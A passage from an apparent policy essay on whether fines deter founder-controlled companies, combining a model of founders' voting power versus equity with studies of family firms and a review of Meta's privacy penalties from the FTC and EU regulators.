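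Mendelson's *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (2002) comes closest to stating the result for legal penalties. She considers a rule that would make shareholders pay for their company's wrongdoing in proportion to their holdings, and concludes that it would probably not fully deter a controlling shareholder who gets special benefits from the company's activity. A fine on the company has the same weakness, because shareholders also bear it in proportion to their holdings.

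A fine that would deter a company that cares only about profit can fail to deter a founder who also gets a modest private benefit from an early release. The maximum expected fine calculated earlier under the EU's 3% cap was $800 million more than Meta would gain by releasing a model three months early. It wouldn't deter Zuckerberg if the early release gave him a private benefit worth more than $108 million, his 13.5% share of that difference. That is about 0.05% of his roughly $200 billion shareholding.

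### When the founder dislikes the violation

The wedge also magnifies a founder's reluctance. In the last row of the table, a founder with 13% of the equity would pay $10 million to avoid the violation, perhaps out of concern for its victims. The founder's share of the $100 million gain is only $13 million. An expected fine of about $23 million is enough to deter the violation because it reduces that share to $10 million. If the founder would pay $13 million or more, no fine is needed.

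A hired manager's conscience gives less protection against misconduct than a controlling founder's. Admati and colleagues point out that shareholders who want profitable misconduct can raise a reluctant manager's share of the profits or hire someone with fewer scruples. Outside shareholders can't replace a controlling founder or impose a new pay contract. *Excess control rights in family firms*, a study of financial misconduct, also identifies a way that voting power greater than an owner's equity stake can benefit a firm, although most research treats it as harmful.

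For a reluctant founder, a larger stake can therefore make a violation more likely, because it increases the profit the founder weighs against their scruples. Davis and Pargendler (2023) make a similar point about bribery in *Corruption and Controlling Shareholders*. Controlling shareholders often have more reason than other shareholders to arrange a bribe that raises the company's value, partly because they own so much of it. Requiring founders to hold more equity would help when *b* is positive but could encourage violations when it is negative.

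### How much is a personal penalty worth?

Suppose the founder also expects to pay a personal penalty of *K* if the company commits the violation. Here *K* is already multiplied by the chance of paying it, and neither the company nor an insurer reimburses the founder. The condition becomes

*pF* + *K*/α ≥ *g* + *b*/α.

One dollar of expected personal penalty therefore replaces 1/α dollars of expected corporate fine. That is about $2.40 for a founder with 42% of the equity, about $7.70 for one with 13%, and $250 for the hired manager in Admati and colleagues' example, who starts with 0.4% of the profits.

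A personal penalty could also deter the founder without any corporate fine. It would have to be at least α*g* + *b*, the founder's share of the profit plus the private benefit. In the example with a $50 million private benefit, that is $150 million for a sole owner, $92 million for the founder with 42%, and $63 million for the founder with 13%. Deterring a founder with a small stake therefore takes a smaller personal penalty, although it takes a larger corporate fine.

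Admati and colleagues found that shareholders would struggle to offset a large personal fine by adjusting the manager's share of profits. In their example, the manager earns 0.02 and faces a flat personal fine of 0.04. To make the misconduct worthwhile for the manager again, shareholders would have to raise that share from 0.4% to almost 9.3%. This would cost them 0.44, more than the 0.25 corporate fine they were willing to pay. Reimbursing the manager would be much cheaper. If a founder's company reimburses the founder, the penalty becomes another corporate fine, and the founder bears only a fraction α of it.

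### Why a founder might respond more than a hired manager

A founder with 13% of a company loses $13 million when it pays a $100 million fine, while a chief executive with 0.4% loses $400,000. Hired managers also have private reasons to break rules, such as meeting a target or getting a better job elsewhere. If a violation earns the company $100 million and gives the executive with 0.4% a private benefit of $1 million, the expected fine has to be $350 million to deter them, unless the shareholders step in. The founder with 42% in the table requires an expected fine of $219 million, despite a private benefit of $50 million.

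The threat of dismissal can change this comparison. Suppose the executive's job is worth $20 million, the chance of a fine is one in three, and a fine leads to dismissal half the time. The expected loss from dismissal is then $3.3 million, which exceeds the $1.4 million the executive expects to gain from the violation, so the threat of dismissal is enough to deter the executive even if the fine is tiny. But shareholders who profit from the misconduct have little reason to dismiss anyone for it. A founder is therefore probably easier to deter than a badly supervised manager but harder to deter than a well supervised one.

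Founders may also take a longer view. A chief executive who plans to leave in three years can ignore a fine that is due in five, but a founder who keeps the shares will still pay part of it. Bebchuk and colleagues suggest that controlling families may limit what they take from a company so that it keeps growing for their children. Goshen and Hamdani add that controlling shareholders have much of their wealth tied up in one company, whereas most investors can spread their risk. Such a founder might give a very large fine more weight than its expected cost.

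Founder control also makes it easier to tell who is responsible. Admati and colleagues list diffuse responsibility as one reason authorities struggle to hold individuals to account in large corporations. A founder who wants the company to comply can order the necessary changes without first persuading a board or large investors.

That authority is much less useful if the founder is behind the violation. Davis and Pargendler contrast the bribery schemes at Siemens and Odebrecht. Siemens, a German engineering company without a controlling shareholder, paid $1.6 billion in 2008 over bribes that its agents and employees had arranged. Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction group, agreed to a $3.5 billion settlement in 2016. The Odebrecht family controlled the company, and family members in management had taken part directly in the bribery. A fine on the company, with a discount for a good compliance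 programme, gives the people at the top a reason to police their employees, but it is unlikely to make a company police the person who controls it.

### Why a founder might respond less

Some founders accept large fines because they expect much larger profits than anyone else does. Goshen and Hamdani call this belief the founder's "idiosyncratic vision". The founder thinks a business plan will beat the market but cannot prove it to investors. Henry Ford's investors shut down his first car company and replaced him at the second. He insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became very successful.

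In this theory, all shareholders receive the extra profit in proportion to their holdings. The vision therefore raises the founder's estimate of *g*, not *b*, and the wedge doesn't magnify that increase. If investors expect a violation to earn $100 million but the founder expects $300 million, the expected fine has to be $300 million to deter the founder, regardless of the founder's stake. This is still a serious problem for a regulator, who is more likely to know what investors expect than what the founder believes.

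Goshen and Hamdani distinguish this from the pride, fame, personal satisfaction or political power that only the founder receives. Those belong in *b*, and the wedge magnifies them. The two are hard to separate in practice. A founder may rush out a model partly because being first might be profitable and partly because they want to be the person who built it. On the second motive, *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) warns that a founder may pursue a costly vision that increases the founder's own impact but exposes the company to too much risk.

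Beating a rival is another possible private benefit. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, so overtaking it may be worth more to him than the extra profit. But a founder who skips safety tests mainly for fear of falling behind has less reason to skip them if regulators make competitors run the same tests.

Great wealth probably makes these motives stronger in money terms. A person with $1 million might not pay $100,000 to advance a cause, while a person with $200 billion could pay $200 million and barely notice. Suppose a founder's whole fortune is in a company worth *V*, and the founder would give up a fraction *k* of that fortune for some aim. Then the private benefit is *b* = *k*α*V*, and the extra expected fine is *b*/α = *kV*.

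If the private benefit grows in proportion to the founder's wealth, the founder's stake cancels out, and the extra fine needed depends on the company's size, not on the wedge. Even a *k* of 0.1% adds $1.5 billion to the expected fine needed at Meta and $1.25 billion at SpaceX, at its February 2026 valuation. Under the EU's 3% cap, the maximum expected fine is $2.0 billion for Meta and $155 million for SpaceX. At that *k*, the cap could still deter a violation that earned Meta up to $500 million, but it could not deter SpaceX from anything Musk valued this highly, unless the violation also lost the company money. For routine matters such as late paperwork, *k* is presumably close to zero, and this problem doesn't arise.

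Finally, a founder who controls the company with a small stake escapes both of the usual checks. Bebchuk and colleagues note that such a controller does not bear most of the financial loss, as a majority owner would, and cannot be replaced like a hired manager. Mendelson adds that controlling shareholders can overrule cautious managers, which makes the company more likely to take risks at other people's expense.

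Founder control strengthens an old objection to corporate penalties. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee, 2022) describes a long debate between people who think corporate criminal liability is necessary for deterrence and opponents who say it "punishes the innocent". Meta's outside shareholders cannot vote out the directors to prevent another offence, as shareholders in a widely held company can at least try to do.

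### Harm that the other shareholders don't mind

Founder control can harm the public with or without a conflict between the founder and other shareholders. Shill distinguishes "frolics" from "exploits". A frolic has little to do with the business vision for which investors gave up their votes. For example, a founder might have the company avoid providing contraceptive insurance that the law requires, or donate its money to the founder's old school. An exploit serves the business but harms the public, as when a company uses its size to fund political campaigns against regulation.

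The wedge between founders' voting power and their equity makes frolics much harder to deter. Suppose an illegal frolic costs the company $1 million before any fine but is worth $2 million to its founders, who together hold 9% of the equity, as at Snapchat. The expected fine has to be about $21 million to stop them, because they bear only 9% of the company's losses. A sole owner would need an expected fine of only $1 million.

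Exploits differ because the founder and the other shareholders both profit from them. The gain *g* may be very large, but if *b* is zero, the wedge adds nothing to the required fine. Shill points out that reforms designed to protect investors would not address this conduct at all. Giving Meta's outside shareholders more votes would do little to stop lobbying that makes them richer. Successful lobbying can also weaken future fines by reducing the regulator's budget, and therefore *p*, or by lowering the legal cap.

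Regulators cannot fine companies for some of this conduct. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the government may not suppress political speech on the ground that the speaker is a corporation. Shill notes that the ruling doesn't depend on a company's share structure. At Meta, one person can therefore direct the company's political spending, even though other people own most of the company.

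Shill also sees possible social benefits but takes no position on whether they outweigh the drawbacks. A founder who doesn't have to keep persuading investors may create products that benefit many people outside the company. By the same logic, a founder who cared about safety could spend more on it than other shareholders would like.

### What would overturn the result

The founder's condition assumes that the company's value falls by exactly the amount of the fine. If investors take the fine as a sign of worse trouble to come, the shares may fall much further, and a smaller fine would then be enough to deter the founder. The condition also uses the founder's own estimate of *p*, so a founder who is sure of winning in court may ignore a fine that looks large to everyone else.

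Controlling founders may also need new capital and key employees, which votes cannot secure. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that a controller with a bad reputation has to pay more to raise new capital. They give the example of Menatep, a Russian firm accused of stripping profits from the subsidiaries of an oil company it controlled. When Menatep bought another oil company, the share price of that company's subsidiary fell sharply. The need to protect a reputation with investors is probably stronger for a developer that has to keep raising money than for Meta, which can pay for much of its AI spending from profits. However, investors mainly punish a founder for taking money from them, and they may tolerate harm to other people. Key employees could also leave over a violation they found unacceptable, which would reduce *g*.

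Another assumption is that the private benefit doesn't depend on the fine. Some founders might be ashamed of a public penalty, which would make it more effective, while others might enjoy defying the regulator. If each dollar of a fine gave the founder more than α dollars' worth of satisfaction (13 cents for a founder with 13% of the equity), a larger fine would make the violation more attractive. This seems very unlikely for a fine of several billion dollars, but possible for a small one that brings a lot of publicity.

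A regulator can find α in a company's public filings, but it has to infer the private benefit *b* from what the founder says and does. Even the sign of *b* may differ from one violation to the next.

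## What do studies of founder- and family-controlled companies show?

A fine deters a founder less if the founder has private reasons to want the violation, and more if the founder dislikes it. Theory cannot show which is more common. Researchers have looked for evidence at founder- and family-controlled companies, though mostly in industries older than AI. They have measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse: share prices, violations that regulators punish, and conduct after punishment.

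### Share prices when the controller's legal risk rises

In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled in *Iridium* that a company has criminal intent if the people who control it do. This increased the risk for companies controlled by an individual or family, because prosecutors could easily identify whose intent would count. Aggarwal (2026), in *Corporate Criminal Liability and Firm Value*, compared these companies with other Indian companies using abnormal returns, the gains or losses left after allowing for normal market movements. Over the five days after the ruling, abnormal returns were 0.72 to 0.86 percentage points lower at the companies controlled by an individual or family.

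The fall was larger where punishment was more likely or more costly. It was concentrated in family-controlled companies within business groups, and these companies lost more than a percentage point. Companies that sold to consumers also lost more, probably because consumers can stop buying after a scandal. The fall was smaller in corruption-prone industries, where political connections may protect companies from prosecution. It was also smaller when foreign institutions owned more of a company's shares because, according to Aggarwal, those institutions were already monitoring the controllers.

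This is fairly good evidence that investors took the new legal risk seriously, even in a country with slow and sometimes corrupt courts, but much weaker evidence of deterrence. If investors expected controllers to keep breaking the law, the share price would fall by the expected penalties. If they expected controllers to give up profitable crimes, it would fall by the lost profits. It could also fall at a law-abiding company that now needed more lawyers. Only the second case involves better behavior, and the fall in share price is not enough to distinguish it from the other two.

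Aggarwal also found that family- and individual-controlled companies increased their legal spending by about 10% relative to other companies in the years after the ruling, with no such increase beforehand. But the extra spending may have helped companies obey the law or helped them avoid conviction, and the data were too limited to test long-term effects more directly. Another weakness is that the ruling affected every company on the same day, so the result would be distorted by any other news that week that was especially bad for family companies.

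A 0.8% fall in SpaceX's value would be $10 billion at its February 2026 valuation, more than 20 times its maximum fine under the EU's 3% cap. The Indian percentage is not a forecast for SpaceX, but exposing a controller to criminal law could plausibly cost a company much more than a capped fine does.

South Korea provides more direct evidence of how investors view a controller's punishment, because courts there have convicted the heads of many *chaebols*, large business groups controlled by founding families, such as Samsung and Hyundai. *Estimating the Value of Absolute Power* (Lee and Choi, 2016) found that court decisions about controlling shareholders generally had no significant effect on share prices across the group. When a controller went into custody, 46% of the group's companies gained and 54% lost. Companies in which the controller held a large share of the equity tended to gain,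 while those with better growth prospects tended to lose.

*Effect of the Absence of Unethical Controlling Shareholders on Firm Value* (Lee and Lee, 2022) examines 43 cases between 2006 and 2015 in which a controller was absent because of imprisonment. Lee and Lee expected the companies' value to rise but found no significant effect. With only 43 cases, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Investors' relief that a dishonest controller was gone may also have been offset by worry about who would run the business.

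Kim (2017), in *Dominant Stockholder Illegality and Enterprise Value*, examined profits instead of share prices in five cases from the ten largest groups. Profitability fell between the leader's indictment and the final judgment, then rose when the leader returned. This is very weak evidence that the leader's absence caused the fall. Samsung's case, for example, ran from April 2008 to August 2009, during the global financial crisis.

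AI developers look more like the fast-growing companies in Lee and Choi's study. If investors believe that much of a developer's future value depends on its founder, they may not want the founder removed even after serious misconduct. Giving investors more votes would then do little to make a fine more effective.

### How much does a company lose beyond the fine?

A sanctioned company can also lose customers and business partners and have to pay more for finance. Researchers usually estimate this reputational loss by subtracting the fine and other direct legal costs from the abnormal fall in the company's market value. If a company pays a £1 million fine and its value falls by £10 million, the reputational loss is about £9 million.

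This is close to the average in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2011), which found that companies punished by British financial regulators suffered reputational losses almost nine times their fines. These losses are easier to measure in Britain because the regulators made a single announcement that included the full penalty. In many other countries, news of an investigation comes out in stages, so it is harder to tell how much of the fall in share price each piece of news caused.

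The American evidence on fraud is similar. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that US authorities had pursued for misreporting their finances, and estimated that the reputational loss was about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

If the reputational loss is *m* times the fine, the founder's condition from the previous section becomes

*pF*(1 + *m*) ≥ *g* + *b*/α.

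In the earlier example, a violation earned the company $100 million and was worth another $50 million to a founder with 13% of the equity. Without reputational losses, deterring the founder required an expected fine of $485 million. If *m* is nine, about $48 million is enough. This works even if nobody can dismiss the founder, because the loss reduces the value of the founder's own shares.

But *m* depends heavily on who the victims are. Armour and colleagues found reputational losses only when the misconduct hurt people who trade with the company, such as customers and investors. When a company was fined for harming third parties, its share price barely moved and may have risen slightly. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) similarly found that after environmental violations in the United States, the fall in a company's market value was about as large as its legal penalty. In a column for VoxEU,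 Armour, Mayer and Polo argued that regulators should therefore impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

For an AI accident that mostly hurts outsiders, *m* is probably close to zero, so the required expected fine goes back to about $485 million. Reputational losses should be more useful when a developer misuses its customers' data or misleads its investors. Many cases fall in between. Meta's users, for instance, pay nothing, so a privacy violation may anger them without costing the company much unless they or advertisers leave.

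The ninefold ratio of reputational losses to fines also can't be assumed to hold for very large fines. Armour and colleagues note that later fines on banks for manipulating interest rates and currency markets were much larger than the ones they had studied. A £1 million fine can reveal that a business is dishonest and cause a loss many times larger than the fine. A $6 billion fine on Meta would probably not cause another $54 billion of reputational losses, especially if investors already knew about the conduct.

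Company structure may also affect how much a scandal lowers a company's share price. *The Shield of Ownership* (Crippa, 2023) examined 264 bribery scandals at 214 companies under investigation for breaking American anti-corruption law. Crippa used a machine-learning method to estimate how each share price would have moved without the news. When the parent company was directly involved, it lost nearly $150 million of market value on each of the next two trading days, and more than two weeks later it was still about $517 million below the estimate. When only a subsidiary was involved, he found no statistically significant effect on the parent's share price.

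Crippa suggests that investors may not know who owns the subsidiary, or may think that its legal problems do not threaten the parent's profits. The first explanation is very unlikely for SpaceX's investors, since everyone who follows the company knows that it owns xAI. The second is more plausible, because xAI made up about a fifth of the combined company's value at the merger, and investors who mainly want a share of the rocket and satellite business may not care much about a sanction against Grok or X.

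A falling share price can also attract a takeover bid, but Musk and Zuckerberg could block one. The fall would still reduce their wealth, which would matter more if they needed to sell shares or borrow against them. A founder who plans to hold the shares for decades could ignore a temporary fall, but not a permanent loss of customers.

### Do founder-controlled companies break more rules?

Of these studies, *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility* (Forst, Chavez and colleagues, 2021) most closely matches the theory of the wedge. It found that American dual-class companies had worse social performance the more insiders' control exceeded their economic stake. The relationship was strongest for the treatment of employees and local communities, and weaker at companies with plentiful financial resources. Companies with worse social performance also tended to pay their executives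 more. Forst and colleagues think insiders may cut social spending to keep money available for themselves.

This fits a positive private benefit *b*, but a company can neglect its social responsibilities without breaking the law, for example by giving nothing to its local community. If the result on resources holds more widely, the problem should be smaller at Meta, which has large profits, than at a developer that is short of cash.

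Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski (2022), in *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct*, measured violations directly. They matched data on the boards and owners of 2,844 listed American companies outside finance, from 2007 to 2019, with penalties in Violation Tracker, a database run by the non-profit Good Jobs First. They estimated how each feature of a company was related to the total value and number of its penalties, after allowing for differences such as size, profitability and industry. The table shows the results that bear on founder control.

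| Feature of the company | Total value of penalties | Number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive is the founder | Lower | No clear difference |
| Chief executive is a descendant of the founder | Higher | No clear difference |
| Chief executive has more votes | Higher | No clear difference |
| Chief executive owns more of the shares | Higher | Higher |
| Company has dual-class shares | Lower | Lower |
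| Large outside shareholders own more | Lower | Lower |

Founders in this sample incur smaller penalties than other chief executives, but chief executives with more votes incur larger ones. Taken literally, the estimates imply that the two effects cancel out when a founder has about 20% of the votes. A founder with 61%, as Zuckerberg has at Meta, would be expected to incur larger penalties than a similar chief executive who was not a founder and had no votes. This is a long extrapolation, because very few chief executives in the sample are likely to have had close to 61%.

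The dual-class result is surprising. Eugster and colleagues' estimates are all negative, meaning fewer and smaller penalties, but at one point they describe the relationship as positive. The dual-class companies in their data are a subset of family companies, in which the founder's descendants and their affiliates have at least 5% of the votes and a board seat. The result is therefore weak evidence about companies whose founder is still in charge. The 5% threshold is also far short of control.

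There are other reasons for caution. Violation Tracker records penalties, so a company that hides its violations well looks the same as one that obeys the law. The researchers also knew when the authorities imposed each penalty but not when the violation took place. And large outside shareholders may avoid companies with bad records, which would produce the result in the last row of the table even if those shareholders had no influence on conduct.

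Evidence is mixed on whether stock makes executives more careful by exposing them to part of every fine. Older research by Alexander and Cohen, which Eugster and colleagues cite, found less corporate crime where managers owned more of the company. *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance* (Bouwmeester and Matthaei, 2026) also used Violation Tracker, covering 25 years of American fines. It found more violations at companies whose executives received more of their pay in shares and options, and fewer at companies that paid higher fixed salaries relative to their size.

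One explanation is that breaking a rule raises the share price now, and executives may sell their shares before the fine arrives, unlike a founder who keeps his. Options also encourage risk-taking, because the holder gains a lot if a risk succeeds but can lose only the value of the options if it fails. Musk's restricted SpaceX shares could have a similar effect. If he expects to miss a performance target unless he takes a legal risk, he loses little on those shares when a fine lowers the share price.

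Bouwmeester and Matthaei included only companies fined at least once during the period. This makes the companies easier to compare, but it also means the results cannot show whether equity pay leads a law-abiding company to start breaking the law.

### Evidence that family control helps

In *Excess control rights in family firms*, Shi, Connelly and Li studied 2,516 listed Chinese companies from 2003 to 2014. About 40% of their yearly observations came from companies with a wedge. They counted a company as committing financial misconduct when the China Securities Regulatory Commission found it guilty of a securities violation. At family companies, compared with others, a larger wedge was associated with less misconduct. This association was stronger when a family member chaired the board and when the family was well known.

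Their explanation is that a family loses more than money in a scandal, because the public associates the family with the company's behavior. Extra votes help the family control managers who might cause a scandal. In the founder's condition, this makes *b* negative. The explanation also suggests that the same wedge could have opposite effects on misconduct by managers and misconduct the family itself wants.

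Companies in China also stood to lose much more than they would under most AI laws. According to earlier research that Shi and colleagues cite, a conviction typically reduced a company's value by 15% to 25%. For Meta, that would be roughly $225 billion to $375 billion, compared with a maximum fine of $6 billion under the EU's 3% cap. Even a founder with a small stake and a strong private motive would have good reason to avoid a loss that large.

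Securities fraud mainly hurts investors, so findings about it leave unclear whether families are equally careful about harm to outsiders. Berrone and colleagues (2010), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures*, found some evidence that they are. Among 194 American companies that had to report their toxic emissions, the family-controlled ones polluted less than the others, especially when they operated close to home. A family that lives near its factory probably cares what the neighbours think. It is harder to identify a similar group for the developer of an AI model with users all over the world.

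Chen and colleagues (2010) found in *Are Family Firms More Tax Aggressive Than Non-Family Firms?* that large American family companies avoided less tax than non-family companies. The researchers suggest that family owners give up some tax savings because outside investors might suspect that complicated tax schemes hide self-dealing, and would then pay less for the shares. Here outside investors discipline the family without having enough votes to remove it, but only because they fear for their own money.

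Much pollution and tax avoidance is legal, so neither study measures how family companies respond to penalties. Eugster and colleagues also cite work by Agrawal and Chadha, which found that companies corrected their published accounts more often when the chief executive came from the founding family. Overall, the evidence doesn't show that founders and families generally break the law more or less often than other controllers. It somewhat better supports the view that they prevent misconduct that would embarrass them or reduce their wealth.

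### What happens after a punishment?

A company's record after a fine would be the most useful evidence on deterrence, but it is the hardest to interpret. Bouwmeester and Matthaei note that repeat offenders are common in the American data, and cite research that found more repeat offending among companies with more violations. Repeat violations may mean that the fines were too small, or that the company is large, does dangerous work, or gets more inspections after its first offence. To isolate the effect of a fine, researchers would need data on similar companies that broke the same rule and were not punished, and on violations that regulators missed.

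Some companies respond with cosmetic changes. Eugster and colleagues found more violations at companies with a board committee for social responsibility. They doubt that the committees caused the violations, and think companies with bad records created the committees to limit the damage.

*What Constitutes “Too Big to Jail?”* (Choi, Kang and Lee, 2018) analysed the sentences of 252 corporate offenders in Korea, most of them convicted of illegal self-dealing. Judges suspended the sentences of defendants from chaebol, the country's family-controlled business groups, about 10% more often than those of other defendants, and gave them prison terms that were 19 months shorter. The difference remained after the study accounted for the quality of the defence lawyers, and it was larger for the ten biggest groups. Judges often accepted the argument that a crime had helped the group and brought the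 defendant no private gain.

Sangin Park, an economist at Seoul National University, wrote in ProMarket that the usual result is a three-year prison sentence, suspended for five years. He cited a sample of people charged with embezzlement or breach of duty between 2004 and 2008. None of the 28 from large business groups received a prison sentence without probation, compared with 19 of the 50 from other listed companies.

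Many of the controllers returned to power quickly. Lee Kun-hee resigned as chairman of Samsung in April 2008 after prosecutors charged him with tax evasion and breach of duty. In August 2009 he received a suspended sentence, his second after one in the 1990s. He received a presidential pardon by the end of that year and returned as chairman in March 2010.

Cho Hyun-beom, chairman of the tyre group Hankook & Company, broke the law again after being convicted of bribery and breach of trust. His three-year sentence for those crimes, suspended for four years, became final in November 2020, according to Asia Business Daily. In May 2025 another court sentenced him to three years in prison for embezzlement and breach of trust, Financial News (2025) reported. Six months of that sentence was for crimes committed before the 2020 judgment became final, and the rest was for later ones. An appeal court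 reduced the total to two years.

These cases show that a conviction alone may not change how a controller behaves. They don't show that personal punishment fails, because most of these controllers spent little or no time in prison and kept control of their companies. Kim's remark that misconduct at the conglomerates had not been declining is also hard to interpret, because the expected punishment was so light. There is no good comparison group of controllers who committed the same crimes and served full sentences.

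### How far do these results apply to AI developers?

Aggarwal's Indian result probably carries over in part, because investors anywhere can recognise that a company is at greater risk if the law attributes its controller's intent to the company. But the Indian ruling has no close equivalent under the main European AI and platform laws, which impose administrative fines and usually don't require prosecutors to prove that the founder had criminal intent.

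The Chinese result applies less well to AI developers, because a founder may personally decide to release a model early. It is more relevant to routine compliance, such as keeping proper records or protecting customers' data.

The American data are closer in law and culture, but they mostly cover different violations. Of the 24,355 violations in Eugster and colleagues' sample, about 61% concerned workplace safety, with an average penalty of $200,000, and only about 5% concerned consumer protection. Managers far below the chief executive make many of the decisions that lead to a safety fine, whereas decisions about when to release a frontier model are likely to involve the chief executive.

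Dual-class shares are also a poor proxy for a founder who cannot be removed. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (Adams, 2026) finds no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others. Most of these companies are worth much less than Meta or SpaceX, and many have founders who share power or have left. Even an accurate average across them could be a bad guide to Musk or Zuckerberg.

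Two clear cases are too few to estimate a separate statistical relationship for founder-controlled AI developers. The enforcement records of Meta, X and xAI are much smaller samples than those in any of these studies, but they involve the same founders and, in several cases, the same laws.

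## Did fines change what Meta did?

Among founder-controlled companies that build frontier AI, Meta has by far the longest record of large fines. Most of the cases concern Facebook and Instagram, not AI models, but Mark Zuckerberg has controlled the company throughout. The table compares the main sanctions with Meta's results in the year before each.

| Authority and date | Conduct | Amount | Share of revenue (operating profit) | What changed |
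|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 2012 | Deceiving users about privacy | None | None | Privacy programme with outside assessments |
| FTC, 2019 | Breaking the 2012 order | $5 billion | 9% (20%) | Much larger privacy programme, new oversight |
| Irish data regulator, January 2023 | Personalised ads without a valid legal basis | €390 million | 0.4% (1.4%) | New legal basis, which also failed |
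| Irish data regulator, May 2023 | Sending Europeans' data to the US | €1.2 billion | 1.1% (4.5%) | Little, because a new EU–US agreement allowed the transfers |
| European Commission, April 2025 | Making users pay or accept tracking | €200 million | 0.1% (0.3%) | Choice of less personalised ads from January 2026 |
| US states, August 2026 | Harm to teenagers | Up to $18 billion | 9% (22%) | Time limits and night-time blocks for teenagers |
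| New Mexico court, 2026 | Privacy violations | $25 billion | 12% (30%) | Too early to tell |

Investors hardly reacted to the fines themselves. MIT Technology Review noted that Facebook's shares rose when news of the 2019 FTC penalty leaked. They also rose about 1% on the day of the €1.2 billion fine, and about 4% on the day of the €200 million fine, during a wider market rally. Investors had usually priced the fines in already, so these rises don't show that the fines cost nothing. Facebook had set aside $3 billion for the FTC penalty in April 2019, for example.

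The scandal behind the fine had a much larger effect on Facebook's share price than the fine did. In March 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook users. The shares lost about 18% of their value, or nearly $100 billion, in less than two weeks, but had recovered by the middle of May.

### The order that Facebook broke

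In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of making private information public and of giving apps and advertisers data it had promised not to share. The resulting order, final in August 2012, banned the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices. It carried no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first privacy violation. *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019) asks Congress to change this.

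According to the FTC (2019), Facebook broke the order within four months. It removed a notice from its main privacy page telling users that their friends' apps could collect their data, but kept sharing the data. In 2014 it said it would stop, but it gave existing apps another year and kept sharing the data with some developers until at least June 2018. The FTC also alleged that Facebook often decided how to enforce its rules against apps that broke them based on whether it made money from the developer, and that it used phone numbers collected for security to target ads.

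Facebook settled with the FTC in July 2019 for $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere, and paid in April 2020. The commissioners approved the deal 3–2. The majority argued that the sum "far exceeds what the Commission could expect to receive" after years of litigation, Law & Crime reported. Commissioner Wilson added that the FTC had no legal power to remove Zuckerberg, so the order restricted his control over privacy decisions through a board committee, compliance officers and personal certifications.

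The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) objected that the majority had approved the deal without estimating how much Facebook gained from the violations. In 2012, the FTC had fined Google $22.5 million for breaking a similar order, when Google's estimated gain was $4 million. Chopra thought Facebook's gain alone was probably well above $5 billion.

Facebook's financial accounts give a rough sense of whether he was right. From 2013 to 2018 the company made about $72 billion in operating profit, so the penalty cancelled the gain only if the violations had raised profits by less than about 7%. If Facebook had expected a 50% chance of paying, that threshold would have been about 3.5%. Nobody outside the company knows the true figure, but easy access to users' data helped Facebook attract app developers just as its business was moving to phones, so a gain of more than 3.5%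 seems quite plausible.

The second dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, wanted to take Facebook to court. She doubted that the order would have "a meaningful disciplining effect", because it placed no real limits on the collection and use of data. Both dissenters also opposed the release of claims against Zuckerberg and other executives. That release later led shareholders to sue over whether the company had paid extra to shield Zuckerberg. Chopra pointed out that the majority could not cite any deposition of Zuckerberg, although the press had reported that banning an app required his personal approval. If that report was accurate, the person whose conduct the fine was meant to change bore only about 13% of it, or $650 million.

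### The FTC's third attempt

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken its promises again, by misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids and by letting some apps keep collecting data after it had said they would lose access. An independent assessor had also found serious weaknesses in Meta's new privacy programme. Some of the alleged conduct took place before the 2020 order took effect, which makes the allegations weaker evidence of how Meta responded to the $5 billion penalty.

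This time the agency proposed restrictions instead of a fine. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, it wanted to bar Meta from using minors' data for advertising or algorithms, and from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no weaknesses. For an AI developer, a ban on launches could cost far more than $5 billion.

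Meta has spent more than three years challenging the FTC's power to make these changes. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, described the dispute as the "third round" over Meta's privacy orders. In January 2025 the FTC ruled that it had the power (*Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, 2025). Commissioner Andrew Ferguson (2025), a Republican who soon became chairman, supported the result. The appeals court then revived Meta's challenge, and the restrictions had not taken effect by April 2026, when the government was still asking a lower court to reject the challenge (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*, 2026).

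### In Europe, orders mattered more than fines

Between 2021 and 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, fined the company and its subsidiaries about €2.8 billion. Meta has paid very little of this. Under Irish law, the regulator cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it or the company has lost its appeal. In February 2026, the EU's highest court allowed WhatsApp to continue challenging a €225 million fine from 2021.

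By December 2024, companies had paid only about €20 million, or 0.6%, of the fines the Irish regulator imposed from 2020 to October 2024, according to press reports. The fines in the regulator's published decisions for that period add up to about €3.3 billion, so the percentage is plausible. Most of the money collected probably came from one €17 million fine on Meta. A company that appeals a European Commission fine, by contrast, has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

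The delay is valuable to Meta. At a 10% annual return, paying €1.2 billion after five years costs the same as paying about €745 million immediately.

The €1.2 billion fine is the largest under the GDPR, but the Irish regulator had originally proposed no fine, and other European regulators overruled it. The decision also ordered Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States within about five months. Meta had warned investors that such an order could force it to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. Before the deadline, the EU approved a new agreement on data transfers, so Meta continued the transfers.

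The dispute over personalised advertising did lead to product changes, although they took three years:

- In January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million and rejected its claim that personalised ads were part of its contract with users. Meta kept showing the ads and claimed a "legitimate interest" in them instead.
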